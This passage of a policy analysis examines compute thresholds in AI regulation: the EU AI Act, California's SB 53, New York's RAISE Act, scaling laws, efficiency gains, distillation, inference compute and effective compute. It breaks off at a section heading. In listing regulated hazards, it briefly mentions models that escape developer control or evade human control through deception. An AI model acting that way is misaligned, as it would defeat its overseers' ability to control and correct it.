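Which stages of training to include matters more. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from a large body of text. They wrote in 2024 that fine-tuning, the later stage that adapts the model, usually added about 1%. The AI Act's recitals also count fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data, and California's law also counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. The broader count now looks wiser, because when xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it reported spending about as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pre-training. Counting only pre-training would have left out about half the total.

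Some models, called mixtures of experts, send each token through only part of the network. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token. Its developer trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP with the smaller parameter count, a third of the EU threshold, and 6.0 × 10²⁵ with the larger, six times the threshold. Hooker complained in 2024 that no policy explained how to treat such models. A rule that counts the operations the chips perform gives the smaller figure.

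### Why more compute has meant lower prediction error

A model's loss is low when it gives a high probability to the token that comes next. A model with more parameters can store more patterns, and training on more text exposes it to rare patterns often enough for it to learn them. Both require more compute. Hooker notes that models learn common patterns early and that most of the gain from extra size is on rare ones, which helps explain why each further improvement takes more compute than the last.

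Scaling laws describe this relationship with an equation. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known one in 2022, and Besiroglu and colleagues corrected its numbers in 2024. With N for the number of parameters and D for the number of training tokens, the corrected version is:

loss = 1.82 + 482 / N^0.348 + 2,085 / D^0.366

The 1.82 term is error that no amount of compute would remove, because text is never fully predictable. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow. The table applies the equation to models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, a common ratio. The researchers fitted the equation to much smaller training runs, so the table's values are extrapolations.

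| Training compute (FLOP) | Predicted loss | Typical probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 1.96 | 14.1% |
| 10²⁵ | 1.91 | 14.8% |
| 10²⁶ | 1.88 | 15.3% |

Each tenfold increase in training compute removes about a third of the error that more compute can still remove. The curve is smooth, with no natural threshold at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations.

A rise of half a percentage point also wouldn't show whether a model had learned to plan a cyberattack, because loss is an average over all kinds of text, most of which has nothing to do with any danger. The sudden jumps in ability mentioned earlier are another problem. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, gives the example of arithmetic in the models that led up to GPT-3. The smaller models scored close to zero, and performance jumped at about 2 × 10²² FLOP.

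Some of these jumps come from the way people score a task. Suppose a task has 50 steps and fails if any one of them goes wrong. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish the task about 8% of the time, and one that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish it about 61% of the time. The underlying skill improved slightly, but a user would see the model go from rarely finishing the task to usually finishing it. For a dangerous task, the measure that matters is how often the model finishes the whole task.

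Hooker argues that scaling laws have proved reliable only for predicting loss. Some specific abilities do follow a predictable curve, such as code generation, which Hooker says has done so across ten orders of magnitude of compute. Others have been erratic, and many of the published curves are based on fewer than 100 models. A regulator worried about a named danger could at least test smaller models and plot a curve. For an unlisted danger, the regulator has no results to plot and has to choose the threshold on other grounds.

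### The European Union's threshold

The AI Act reserves its strictest rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model falls into this group if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model below that threshold as having systemic risk.

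A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that its model will meet it. According to a recital cited by the law firm Pinsent Masons, providers should know in advance because they have to plan large training runs and reserve the computing power. The provider must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft.

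The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply (PPC Land, *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*).

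Of the current laws, the EU AI Act comes closest to a catch-all trigger. It defines systemic risk by the scale of the effect, such as serious harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and by the risk's link to the capabilities of the most advanced models. The definition does not require any particular weapon or kind of attack.

A provider can contest the presumption by arguing that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, such arguments should rest on the model's capabilities, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) instead interprets the Act as setting two separate conditions, high-impact capabilities and systemic risk. On that reading, a provider could admit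 that its model is among the strongest and still argue that it poses no systemic risk.

The guidelines' approach suits a catch-all trigger better. Someone arguing that a strong model is safe can address only risks that have been identified, but evidence that a model is weak counts against any danger that depends on strength, including one nobody has described.

When the Commission considers designating a model below the line, it uses the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. These are:

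- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute
- the types of input and output
- benchmark results, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, which the law presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users
- the number of registered end users

The European Commission has indicated that autonomy or tool use can be decisive for models that underlie AI agents, though it calls its views on agents preliminary. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, the protein model, partly because of its unusual inputs and outputs. Designation can therefore cover a model that the compute threshold misses, but only after somebody has noticed the model and argued for designating it.

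The 2025 guidelines also place a provider's duties on a company that modifies someone else's model, if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is more than the threshold for a whole new model. An earlier draft, which Pinsent Masons described, set the limit at a third of that threshold, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Fine-tuning that used 1% of the original compute would fall far below either limit, so the compute rule would not make the company a provider even if the fine-tuning gave the model a dangerous new ability.

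### California, New York and the revoked federal order

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a report before releasing a new model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

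Although the trigger is general, the law defines catastrophic risk with a list of hazards. The definition covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage, but only if it happens in one of three ways: the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

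New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure of 10²⁶. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that brought it closer to California's law, and it is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Large developers will have to publish a safety framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Like California's law, the act mainly covers a set of named catastrophes.

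President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI was the first rule of this kind. Developers had to notify the federal government when they planned or began training a model above the order's general compute threshold. They also had to report how they protected the model from theft and share the results of red-teaming. The order gave examples of the dangers it was meant to address: helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Because this list was not exhaustive, the order left more room for an unlisted danger than California's definition does.

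| Law | Threshold (operations) | Status in December 2026 | What crossing sets off | Concern behind the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | In force; enforceable since August 2026 | Notification, evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, security | Capability in general |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | In force since January 2026 | Public reports and incident reports; a risk framework for large developers | Named dangers |
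| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Takes effect in January 2027 | A safety framework and incident reports from large developers | Named dangers |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ | Revoked in January 2025 | Notification, security reports, sharing of test results | Named dangers, given as examples |

### How many models are above each line

A handful of models were above the EU threshold in July 2024, but Heim and Koessler found only one, Inflection AI's Inflection-2, whose developer had officially reported crossing it. Outside estimates also put others above it, including GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra.

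More recent counts are rough because leading developers seldom publish their training compute. Two reports from the compliance consultancy Tech Jack Solutions, both using Epoch AI data, disagree on how many notable models exceed 10²⁵. The first gave a figure of 12 in April 2026, and *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) gave more than 30 a month later. The higher figure is more credible, since Epoch AI had already identified more than 30 by mid-2025. Fewer models have passed 10²⁶, and there is no equally good count of them. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, both from 2025, used several times 10²⁶.

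The number of models above the thresholds will keep rising if the thresholds stay where they are. At fourfold growth each year, the largest training runs take about 20 months to grow tenfold, which is the gap between the EU threshold and the American ones. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) gives a central forecast of 165 models above 10²⁵ by the end of 2028, with a plausible range of 103 to 306, and 81 above 10²⁶.

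The Commission can change the EU's threshold through a delegated act, a legal instrument it adopts itself unless the European Parliament or the member states object. The AI Act requires it to do so when the threshold no longer reflects the state of the art. According to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025), France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. The AI scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (February 2026) reported that an internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities.

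By April the Commission still had not committed to changing the threshold. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) warned that the figure risked being outdated because it reflected 2023 technology, and that tens of models would probably pass it in the coming months. The threshold was still 10²⁵ in September, when *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared existing thresholds.

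Whether 10²⁵ is outdated depends on the threshold's purpose. If it is meant to pick out the most advanced models, it is now too low, and most of the models above it are not among the most advanced. Heim and Koessler think this was the intended purpose, because the law defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models and gives no fixed date for that comparison. But if 10²⁵ marks a level at which models become dangerous, the arrival of stronger models is no reason to raise it.

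### Arguments for and against using compute

Heim and Koessler chose compute after comparing it with other possible measures, such as capability tests, estimates of risk and the number of users. Some of these measure the danger more directly, but regulators can't obtain them early or cheaply. Compute is a single number that developers already calculate to plan their budgets. A developer that knows in advance that it will cross the threshold can have strong security in place while the model is still in training. Security arranged only after a test would come too late for that.

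Training compute is also hard to manipulate because, with a given training method, using less of it produces a less capable model. A developer might, by contrast, lower a model's score on a particular benchmark without making the model much weaker. Any fixed compute threshold still becomes less effective over time, as better training methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute.

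Outsiders can also check training compute, at least in principle. Companies that rent out chips can tell how much computing power a customer has used without seeing the model or its training data. Regulators have made little use of this so far. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter from November in which several civil society groups, researchers and members of the European Parliament complain that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They call on the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute use and test results.

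Compute also tracks cost, so a high threshold spares small developers. Heim and Koessler put the price of a 10²⁵ training run at about $7 million and a 10²⁶ run at about $70 million, using an assumption about rental prices that they call rather optimistic. The true figures were probably higher. At their hourly rate, Meta's chip-hours for Llama 3.1 405B would have cost about $56 million, twice what their estimate implies for a model of that size. Heim and Koessler also expect the threshold to protect small developers less over time. The computing power a dollar buys doubles about every 2.1 years, so a training run at a fixed threshold costs a tenth as much after seven years.

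Part of Hooker's criticism is that two models with the same training compute count as equally risky even if only one of them has had safety training. This is defensible for a first filter, because the developer can tell the two apart later by testing them, and a user may be able to remove the safety training. It would be a serious flaw in a rule that imposed restrictions based on compute alone.

Hooker shares the Carnegie Endowment's concern that a threshold for single models can miss a system built from several, and adds that the laws were unclear about whether to sum the components' compute. The Commission can designate a model for its autonomy or tool use, but this only partly addresses the concern because the Commission still judges models individually.

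A single compute threshold also affects different kinds of model unequally. Hooker notes that models covering many languages need more compute to do equally well in each of them. A model covering dozens of languages could therefore cross the threshold and be no more dangerous than an English-only model below it.

*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, the Transformer essay, defends compute thresholds more broadly. Smaller models sometimes beat larger ones, as Hooker's examples show, but the essay points out that the most advanced language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. If dangerous abilities appear first in those models, a compute threshold will catch them, even if it ranks weaker models badly. That pattern has since weakened, as Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Both were probably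 well above 10²⁵, so the EU threshold would still have caught them, but a threshold set just below the largest training run might have missed GPT-5, the stronger model.

Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* also argues that a threshold gives developers another reason to use less compute, which speeds up the trend that undermines the threshold. The effect is probably small for most developers, because compute is expensive and a company that can train an equally good model with half as much already has a strong reason to do so. The incentive matters most for a developer whose next model would be just over the threshold.

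Hooker would also let the threshold move, because a few models use vastly more training compute than the rest and the whole distribution shifts every year. Fixed limits work well for stable quantities, such as the birth weight below which a baby receives extra care. Hooker would rank each year's models on the proposed index and examine the top 5 to 10%. The EU similarly sets its poverty line at 60% of median income, so that it rises with wages.

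A percentile threshold guarantees regulators a steady supply of models to examine, including some already in use, and helps them build expertise. But it ties the number of inspections to the number of models instead of the amount of danger. If developers release 100 models in a year and 30 of them share a dangerous ability, a rule that examines the top tenth will miss at least 20 of those 30. If developers release the same number the next year plus 900 small, harmless models, the rule will examine 100. A developer also can't be sure before training whether its model will end up in the top tenth, so the rule loses part of the benefit of being able to measure compute early.

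Kumar and Manning consider a simpler moving threshold, which covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. They forecast that it would catch a manageable 14 to 16 models a year through 2028. However, once a developer had trained a model with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold would rise to 5 × 10²⁵, and a new model with the same compute and abilities as Llama 3.1 405B would no longer cross it. Heim and Koessler would accept a higher threshold if experience showed that models at the old level posed little risk. But they think it could be right to keep the threshold below the frontier if society adapted too slowly to what those models could do.

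## How cheaper training weakens a compute threshold

A fixed compute threshold can become too high because developers need less compute each year to train a model with the same abilities. Better training methods and data raise algorithmic efficiency, which is how much capability developers get from a given amount of training compute. Once a model above the threshold acquires a dangerous ability, the speed of this improvement determines how soon developers can train a model with the same ability below the threshold.

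### How fast the requirement falls

If efficiency improves by the same factor every year, the compute needed to reach a fixed capability is:

C(t) = C(0) / a^t

C(0) is the training compute of the first model to reach the capability, t is the number of years since then, and a is the yearly efficiency gain. When a is 3, developers need only a third of the previous year's compute each year.

The table applies the formula to a dangerous ability that first appears in a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP. The four values of a come from published estimates.

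| Yearly gain (a) | Compute needed after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 6.3 × 10²⁵ | 3.9 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 10 | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 1.0 × 10²⁴ |
| 60 | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²² |

At a gain of 3, new models with this ability stay above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ for just over two years. At a gain of 60, they can fall below it in about seven months. The second such model could fall below the American threshold of 10²⁶ almost immediately, whatever the gain.

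*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives a range of 3 to 60 for historical estimates of the gain. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is concerned with whether governments could still halt AI development if they decided to. A gain near the top of the range would leave them little time to do so.

### Where the estimates come from

To estimate a, researchers need each model's release date, training compute and some measure of its capability. Developers often keep the compute secret, and benchmarks saturate too quickly to compare models released many years apart, so every estimate uses limited data.

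Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues published the figure of 3 in 2024. They studied language models from 2012 to 2023 and counted only pre-training. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that recalculating their estimate with newer data gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 64, so even the older work does not rule out a figure of 60.

The figure of 60 comes from Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which covers models from 2023 to 2025. Scher, also at MIRI, divided an index averaging ten benchmarks into levels. For each level, Scher fitted a line to the models that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, to estimate how fast the compute requirement fell. A weighted average of the lines gives a yearly gain of 57×, and the median gives 16×.

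The average and the median differ so much because a few levels give extreme results. The gains for single levels run from 2 to about 30,000. The highest comes from a level that xAI's Grok 3 reached first. About a week later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with far less compute, by Epoch AI's estimate. Training methods did not improve that much in a week, so Grok 3 must have used an unusually large amount of compute for its level. Without Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, the average falls to 44 and the median stays at 16. Scher's forecast for the next year was 20, with an 80% chance of a figure between 2 and 200.

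Ho and colleagues made a similar direct comparison with their capability index. They found gains of 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold, and called the method quite unreliable. Their main estimate, about 6-fold a year, comes from a statistical model that separates the effect of more compute from the effect of better methods. That estimate is very sensitive to how much extra compute raises capability.

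How much compute a year of better methods is worth depends heavily on how many index points extra compute adds. As an invented example, suppose that models trained with the same compute gain 8 points a year. If ten times more compute adds 10 points, a year of better methods is worth about 6 times as much compute (10^0.8). If it adds only 5 points, the same year is worth about 40 times as much (10^1.6), because halving the points gained from extra compute squares the result. Scher says that Ho and colleagues based that uncertain figure on only 12 models, all from Meta's Llama series.

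The estimates also measure different things. Scher's figure measures how quickly other developers catch up to a level that someone has already reached. Those developers know the level is possible and can train on text written by stronger models. Catch-up speed is the right measure for a threshold aimed at a known danger. But newer models may also have had more training aimed at the benchmarks in the index, so the figure probably exaggerates how quickly other abilities become cheaper.

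In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested individual innovations by removing them from small models. These explained less than a 10-fold gain in efficiency, out of an estimated 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. Much of the remaining gain appeared only when they trained models of different sizes. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. At 2023 levels of compute, they attribute 72% of the gain, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch to transformers, and most of the rest to a better balance between model size and training data.

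Epoch AI points out that that result involves extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude. If it is right, new methods would help less as developers needed less compute, so *a* would shrink over time. The simple formula would then overstate how far the requirement will fall, and the table's figure of 2.8 × 10²² would be much too low. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach puts the gain at about 1.6 a year when the data and the model size stay the same. That figure excludes gains from better data, which Epoch AI thinks may account for most of the progress.

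Recent summaries still differ on how fast the training compute needed for a given capability falls. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a factor of 2 to 6 a year. Epoch AI's best guess is 10, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pools four estimates and arrives at about 2.5, but focuses mainly on the compute needed to run a model, not to train it. A regulator can be fairly confident that the requirement at least halves every year, but not that it takes two years to fall tenfold.

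### Old abilities spread while leaders find new ones

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that more developers can afford to train a model with a given ability. Training a program to classify a standard set of photographs with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. The performance effect is that a developer with a fixed budget can train a better model. Tucker and colleagues (2020), in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, made the same distinction for more efficient use of training data.

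Pilz and colleagues measure performance per dollar, so the effects they describe also reflect cheaper chips. Cheaper chips let more people pay for the operations a model needs, without reducing the number of operations.

In their model, a company with a very large budget reaches a new ability first. A smaller company reaches it later, and eventually an individual can. By then the large company has moved on to abilities that nobody else has. They therefore expect most new dangers to appear first in the models of the biggest spenders and then spread.

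The two effects are reasons to move a compute threshold in opposite directions. A threshold meant to catch a known danger should fall as the dangerous ability takes less compute to reach. One meant to watch for unknown dangers at the frontier should rise as the largest training runs grow, since those runs produce the models most likely to do something new.

No single compute threshold can track both the known danger and the frontier for long. Suppose that both thresholds start at 10²⁶, that training efficiency improves threefold a year and that the largest training run grows fourfold a year. After two years, the threshold for the known danger should be 1.1 × 10²⁵ and the threshold for the frontier 1.6 × 10²⁷, which is 144 times higher. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, it would be 1,600 times higher.

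Raising the frontier threshold also works only if someone has examined the earlier models well. Pilz and colleagues warn that developers may not notice every dangerous ability in their own models, and that some may become known only after release. If testers miss a dangerous ability in a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, models trained with less compute may later have the same ability but fall below the raised threshold, so nobody would be required to examine them.

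One answer is to have two thresholds. A low one would require tests for dangers on the hazard list, and a high one would require a broader search for dangers that are not on it. Any new danger the search found would go on the list, and models above the low threshold would then have to be tested for it. As the low threshold fell, though, it would cover more and more developers and eventually become unworkable. Barnett gives the extreme case, in which a single consumer graphics card is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

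Pilz and colleagues put more weight on using the time before an ability spreads. Leading developers could warn governments about what their models can do so that governments could prepare defences. In cybersecurity, a stronger model might find and help fix flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Biology may be harder, because even a very capable model might not find a cure for a toxin that a weaker one helped to design.

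Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* estimated that frontier abilities are likely to be widely available in less than a year, in models that run on a personal computer. Some of this spread requires no new training by the user. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, or a thief steals them, anyone with a copy can use the model's abilities without triggering a training threshold.

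### Reinforcement learning after pre-training

The formula treats cheaper training as one steady trend. In a 2025 essay written with policy researchers at Google DeepMind, Epoch AI argues that changes in how developers train and use models are a bigger problem. If the only change were more efficient pre-training, regulators could update the threshold periodically. But some kinds of computation now improve a model much more per operation than others, and a compute threshold counts them all equally.

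Reinforcement learning is the main example. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which it believes OpenAI built by further training GPT-4o to reason before answering. The extra training probably used less than 10% of the pre-training compute. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test, and from 50% to 95% on a set of hard mathematics problems. Part of the gain came from letting o1 reason for longer. According to Epoch AI, spending the same compute on more pre-training would have made almost no difference.

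Developers then increased the compute used for reinforcement learning about tenfold every three to five months, according to Epoch AI's 2025 figures, until it roughly matched pre-training compute in Grok 4.

This reduces the problem for a threshold that counts all training. Suppose pre-training takes 100 units of compute and reinforcement learning takes 10. Ten times more reinforcement learning raises the total from 110 to 200, which is less than double. Another tenfold increase raises it to 1,100, which is much more likely to cross a threshold. The problem is worst early on, when a small amount of a new kind of training brings a large improvement.

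The same shift helps explain how GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 with what was probably less training compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) reports that OpenAI chose to expand post-training, the stages after pre-training, on a smaller model. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, each earlier generation of GPT had been about 100 times larger than the one before, and continuing the pattern would have meant about 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training. A regulator who had set a threshold there, expecting the pattern to hold, would have missed OpenAI's next flagship.

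### More computation at the time of use

A user can also get more out of a finished model by letting it reason through more steps, or make many attempts and keep the best one. The compute this uses is called inference compute, and no major compute threshold counts it. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, derive a pattern that researchers had already observed, in which each tenfold increase in inference compute adds about the same number of percentage points to accuracy.

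Repeated attempts are especially useful when it is easy to tell whether one has worked, as it often is in hacking. If a model succeeds on 5% of attempts and the attempts are independent, a user who makes 50 attempts has a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of succeeding at least once, without training the model further.

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari uses hypothetical numbers to show how this could affect a threshold. An ability that takes 10²⁶ operations of training in a model that answers straight away might take only 10²⁴ in a model that reasons for longer or tries repeatedly. That hundredfold difference would reduce the training compute of a model with this ability from ten times the EU's threshold to a tenth of it.

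The cost of running a model may not deter an attacker. Scher cites research in which language models produced working software exploits for about $24 each. Harder tasks could cost far more, and Barnett notes that very heavy use might be practical only in large data centres, where governments could monitor it.

This trade-off also affects estimates of efficiency. Scher gives the example of two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed Qwen2.5-72B, which was released seven and a half months earlier, with about a tenth of the training compute. That corresponds to a roughly 40-fold gain in training efficiency per year. But the newer model writes much longer chains of reasoning and costs more to run, which offsets some of the saving in training.

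Software around a model can also raise its abilities. Epoch AI cites Claude Code, which gives Anthropic's models access to programming tools and makes them much better at coding without extra training.

### Distillation from a stronger model

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The student often learns from the probabilities that the teacher assigns to every possible next token, which contain more information than the correct token alone. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute.

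Meta used distillation for its Llama 4 models, and the smaller ones learned from a much larger one called Behemoth. According to Epoch AI, compute rules typically count the smaller model's training but not the larger one's. A related method is to have a strong model write training text for a weaker one. For Microsoft's phi-4, writing this text took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training. Biden's executive order, unlike the AI Act, did not count this compute.

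Distillation weakens a compute threshold much more when the threshold is meant to catch known dangers than when it is meant to monitor the frontier. Someone has to train the teacher model first, and a strong teacher will probably cross the threshold itself. Epoch AI points out that distillation makes existing abilities cheaper but does not by itself let a developer go beyond the best model trained so far. If the teacher has been thoroughly examined, the student is unlikely to have a completely new ability. The student may still lack the teacher's safeguards, however, and many more people may be able to run it.

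If the teacher's compute were added to the student's, 50 small models distilled from one teacher trained with 10²⁶ FLOP would all cross the threshold, including those too weak to do any harm. It would be more informative for developers to report which teacher they used, so that a regulator could check whether the student had inherited any of the teacher's dangerous abilities.

### Moving the threshold

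The simplest fix is to revise the threshold on a schedule. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) describes a proposal by Erben and colleagues to raise the EU's threshold to 10²⁶ and review it periodically. The AI Act allows such changes but has no formula for making them. Raising the threshold would also exempt many models that are more capable than earlier ones trained with the same compute.

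Reviews may also be too infrequent. If a regulator sets a threshold ten times below the compute that a dangerous ability currently requires, the margin lasts about two years when training efficiency triples each year, but only seven months when it improves 60-fold. An annual review would be frequent enough at the slower rate but too late at the faster one.

Proposed international agreements differ widely in their safety margins. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which specify thresholds. Those four would ban training above levels ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The strictest, by a group led by Scher, would also regulate training from 10²² FLOP and ban post-training above 10²³ FLOP. A separate limit on post-training addresses some of the problems caused by reinforcement learning, because it would prevent a developer from hiding a large amount of it under a generous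 limit on total training compute.

A threshold can also follow the frontier automatically, as in Kumar and Manning's rule, which sets it at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run. This rule would probably have covered GPT-5, because a model can use moderately less compute than the largest run and still be above the threshold. But the rule also means that models with older abilities fall below the threshold sooner, since the threshold rises while the compute needed for those abilities falls.

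The next table compares it with a fixed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. In both cases a dangerous ability first appears in the largest model, which took 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and the compute used in the largest training run then grows fourfold a year.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Months before a new model with the ability can fall below a fixed threshold | Months with a threshold at a tenth of the largest run |
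|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25 | 11 |
| 10 | 12 | 7 |
| 60 | 7 | 5 |

A frontier-relative threshold therefore gives regulators less than a year to find a danger before models with the same ability can be trained with too little compute to cross it. This is acceptable if crossing the threshold leads to a quick, thorough search and any danger found is added to the hazard list. Regulators also have to know how much compute the largest training run used.

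### Counting inference

Including inference in the compute total could close some of the gap, but a simple sum would be misleading. A popular model answers billions of questions, and Ellis-Mohr and colleagues note that running a frontier model often takes much more compute than training it. A model does not become more capable because a million people each ask it a simple question. The relevant measure for a dangerous task is the compute used in a single attempt, or in a series of attempts by the same user.

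Nobody can know that figure before release, because it depends on what users do. Cloud companies could watch for unusually heavy use, but checking each request would intrude on privacy much more than recording large training runs does. Ansari reviewed 20 ways of monitoring or controlling inference and found that the technology behind 15 of them was already in commercial use. None was adequate against a company or agency that had a state's resources, ran the model itself and wanted to evade control. These methods also largely can't monitor or control people who run downloaded models on their own computers.

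A more practical option is to account for inference during testing. Testers could give a model a stated inference budget for each task, matched to what a determined attacker might spend, and report how its results change as the budget grows. This would be a capability test rather than a compute threshold, but testers could still run it after a model crosses such a threshold.

### Effective compute

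Effective compute adjusts a model's training compute for gains in efficiency. If methods have become nine times as efficient since some reference date, a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP has an effective compute of 4.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A threshold in these units would stay at the same level of capability as training became more efficient, so it would solve the main problem of a fixed compute threshold.

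The right adjustment is hard to find. The factor of nine assumes two years at a yearly gain of 3. At a yearly gain of 60, the same model would have an effective compute of 1.8 × 10²⁹, which is 400 times the figure at a gain of 3. A government that relied on published estimates of a would build all of their disagreement into the law.

Anthropic avoided a single industry-wide estimate by comparing its models with its own earlier ones. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in May 2025 and has since been replaced, required a full assessment when a model was "notably more capable" than the last one fully assessed. A model qualified if its effective compute had risen fourfold, judged by automated tests in areas relevant to risk. It also qualified after six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and in methods for getting better results from a model, such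 as better prompts and tools.

To calculate effective compute in this way, a developer can use the old methods to train models with different amounts of compute, then plot their performance against compute. It then tests the new model and uses the curve to estimate how much compute the old methods would have needed to match it. If the earlier model took 10²⁶ FLOP and the old methods would have needed 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new one, effective compute has risen fivefold. That meets the rule even if the new model took only 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

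If training compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows twelvefold a year and takes about seven months to grow fourfold. At that pace, the two conditions were about equally demanding. If efficiency instead grew tenfold a year, the fourfold condition would apply after four and a half months.

The rule had advantages as a general trigger. It did not depend on an absolute level of compute, and it moved with each new assessment. The assessment covered named dangers, but Anthropic also had to make a convincing case that it was not overlooking another threat that carried substantial risk.

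Anthropic described measuring effective compute as an open research question. It measured later improvements in calendar time because it had no metric for them. That was a sensible fallback, but six months could bring either one minor change or a method as important as reasoning.

The measurement is even harder for an outsider, because only the developer has the older training methods and data needed to produce the curve. The result also depends on the choice of tests, since a model may have improved much more at coding than at biology. If new methods help more at larger scales, the result also depends on the performance level chosen for the comparison. Distillation can distort the measurement too, because a student model can appear extremely efficient when most of the compute went into training its teacher.

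Measuring effective compute through performance also loses the early warning that training compute provides. A developer can forecast the result from smaller models, but it has to train and test the new model to be sure. A regulator with access to the finished model could then base the trigger directly on the test results instead of converting them into compute.

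## Task-horizon length as a trigger

If a rule uses test results directly, lawmakers need a score they can interpret when choosing a threshold. A task horizon is measured in human working time, whereas points on a capability index mean little outside that index. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, proposed the task-horizon measure and found that the longest horizon of any model had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

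### How METR measures a horizon

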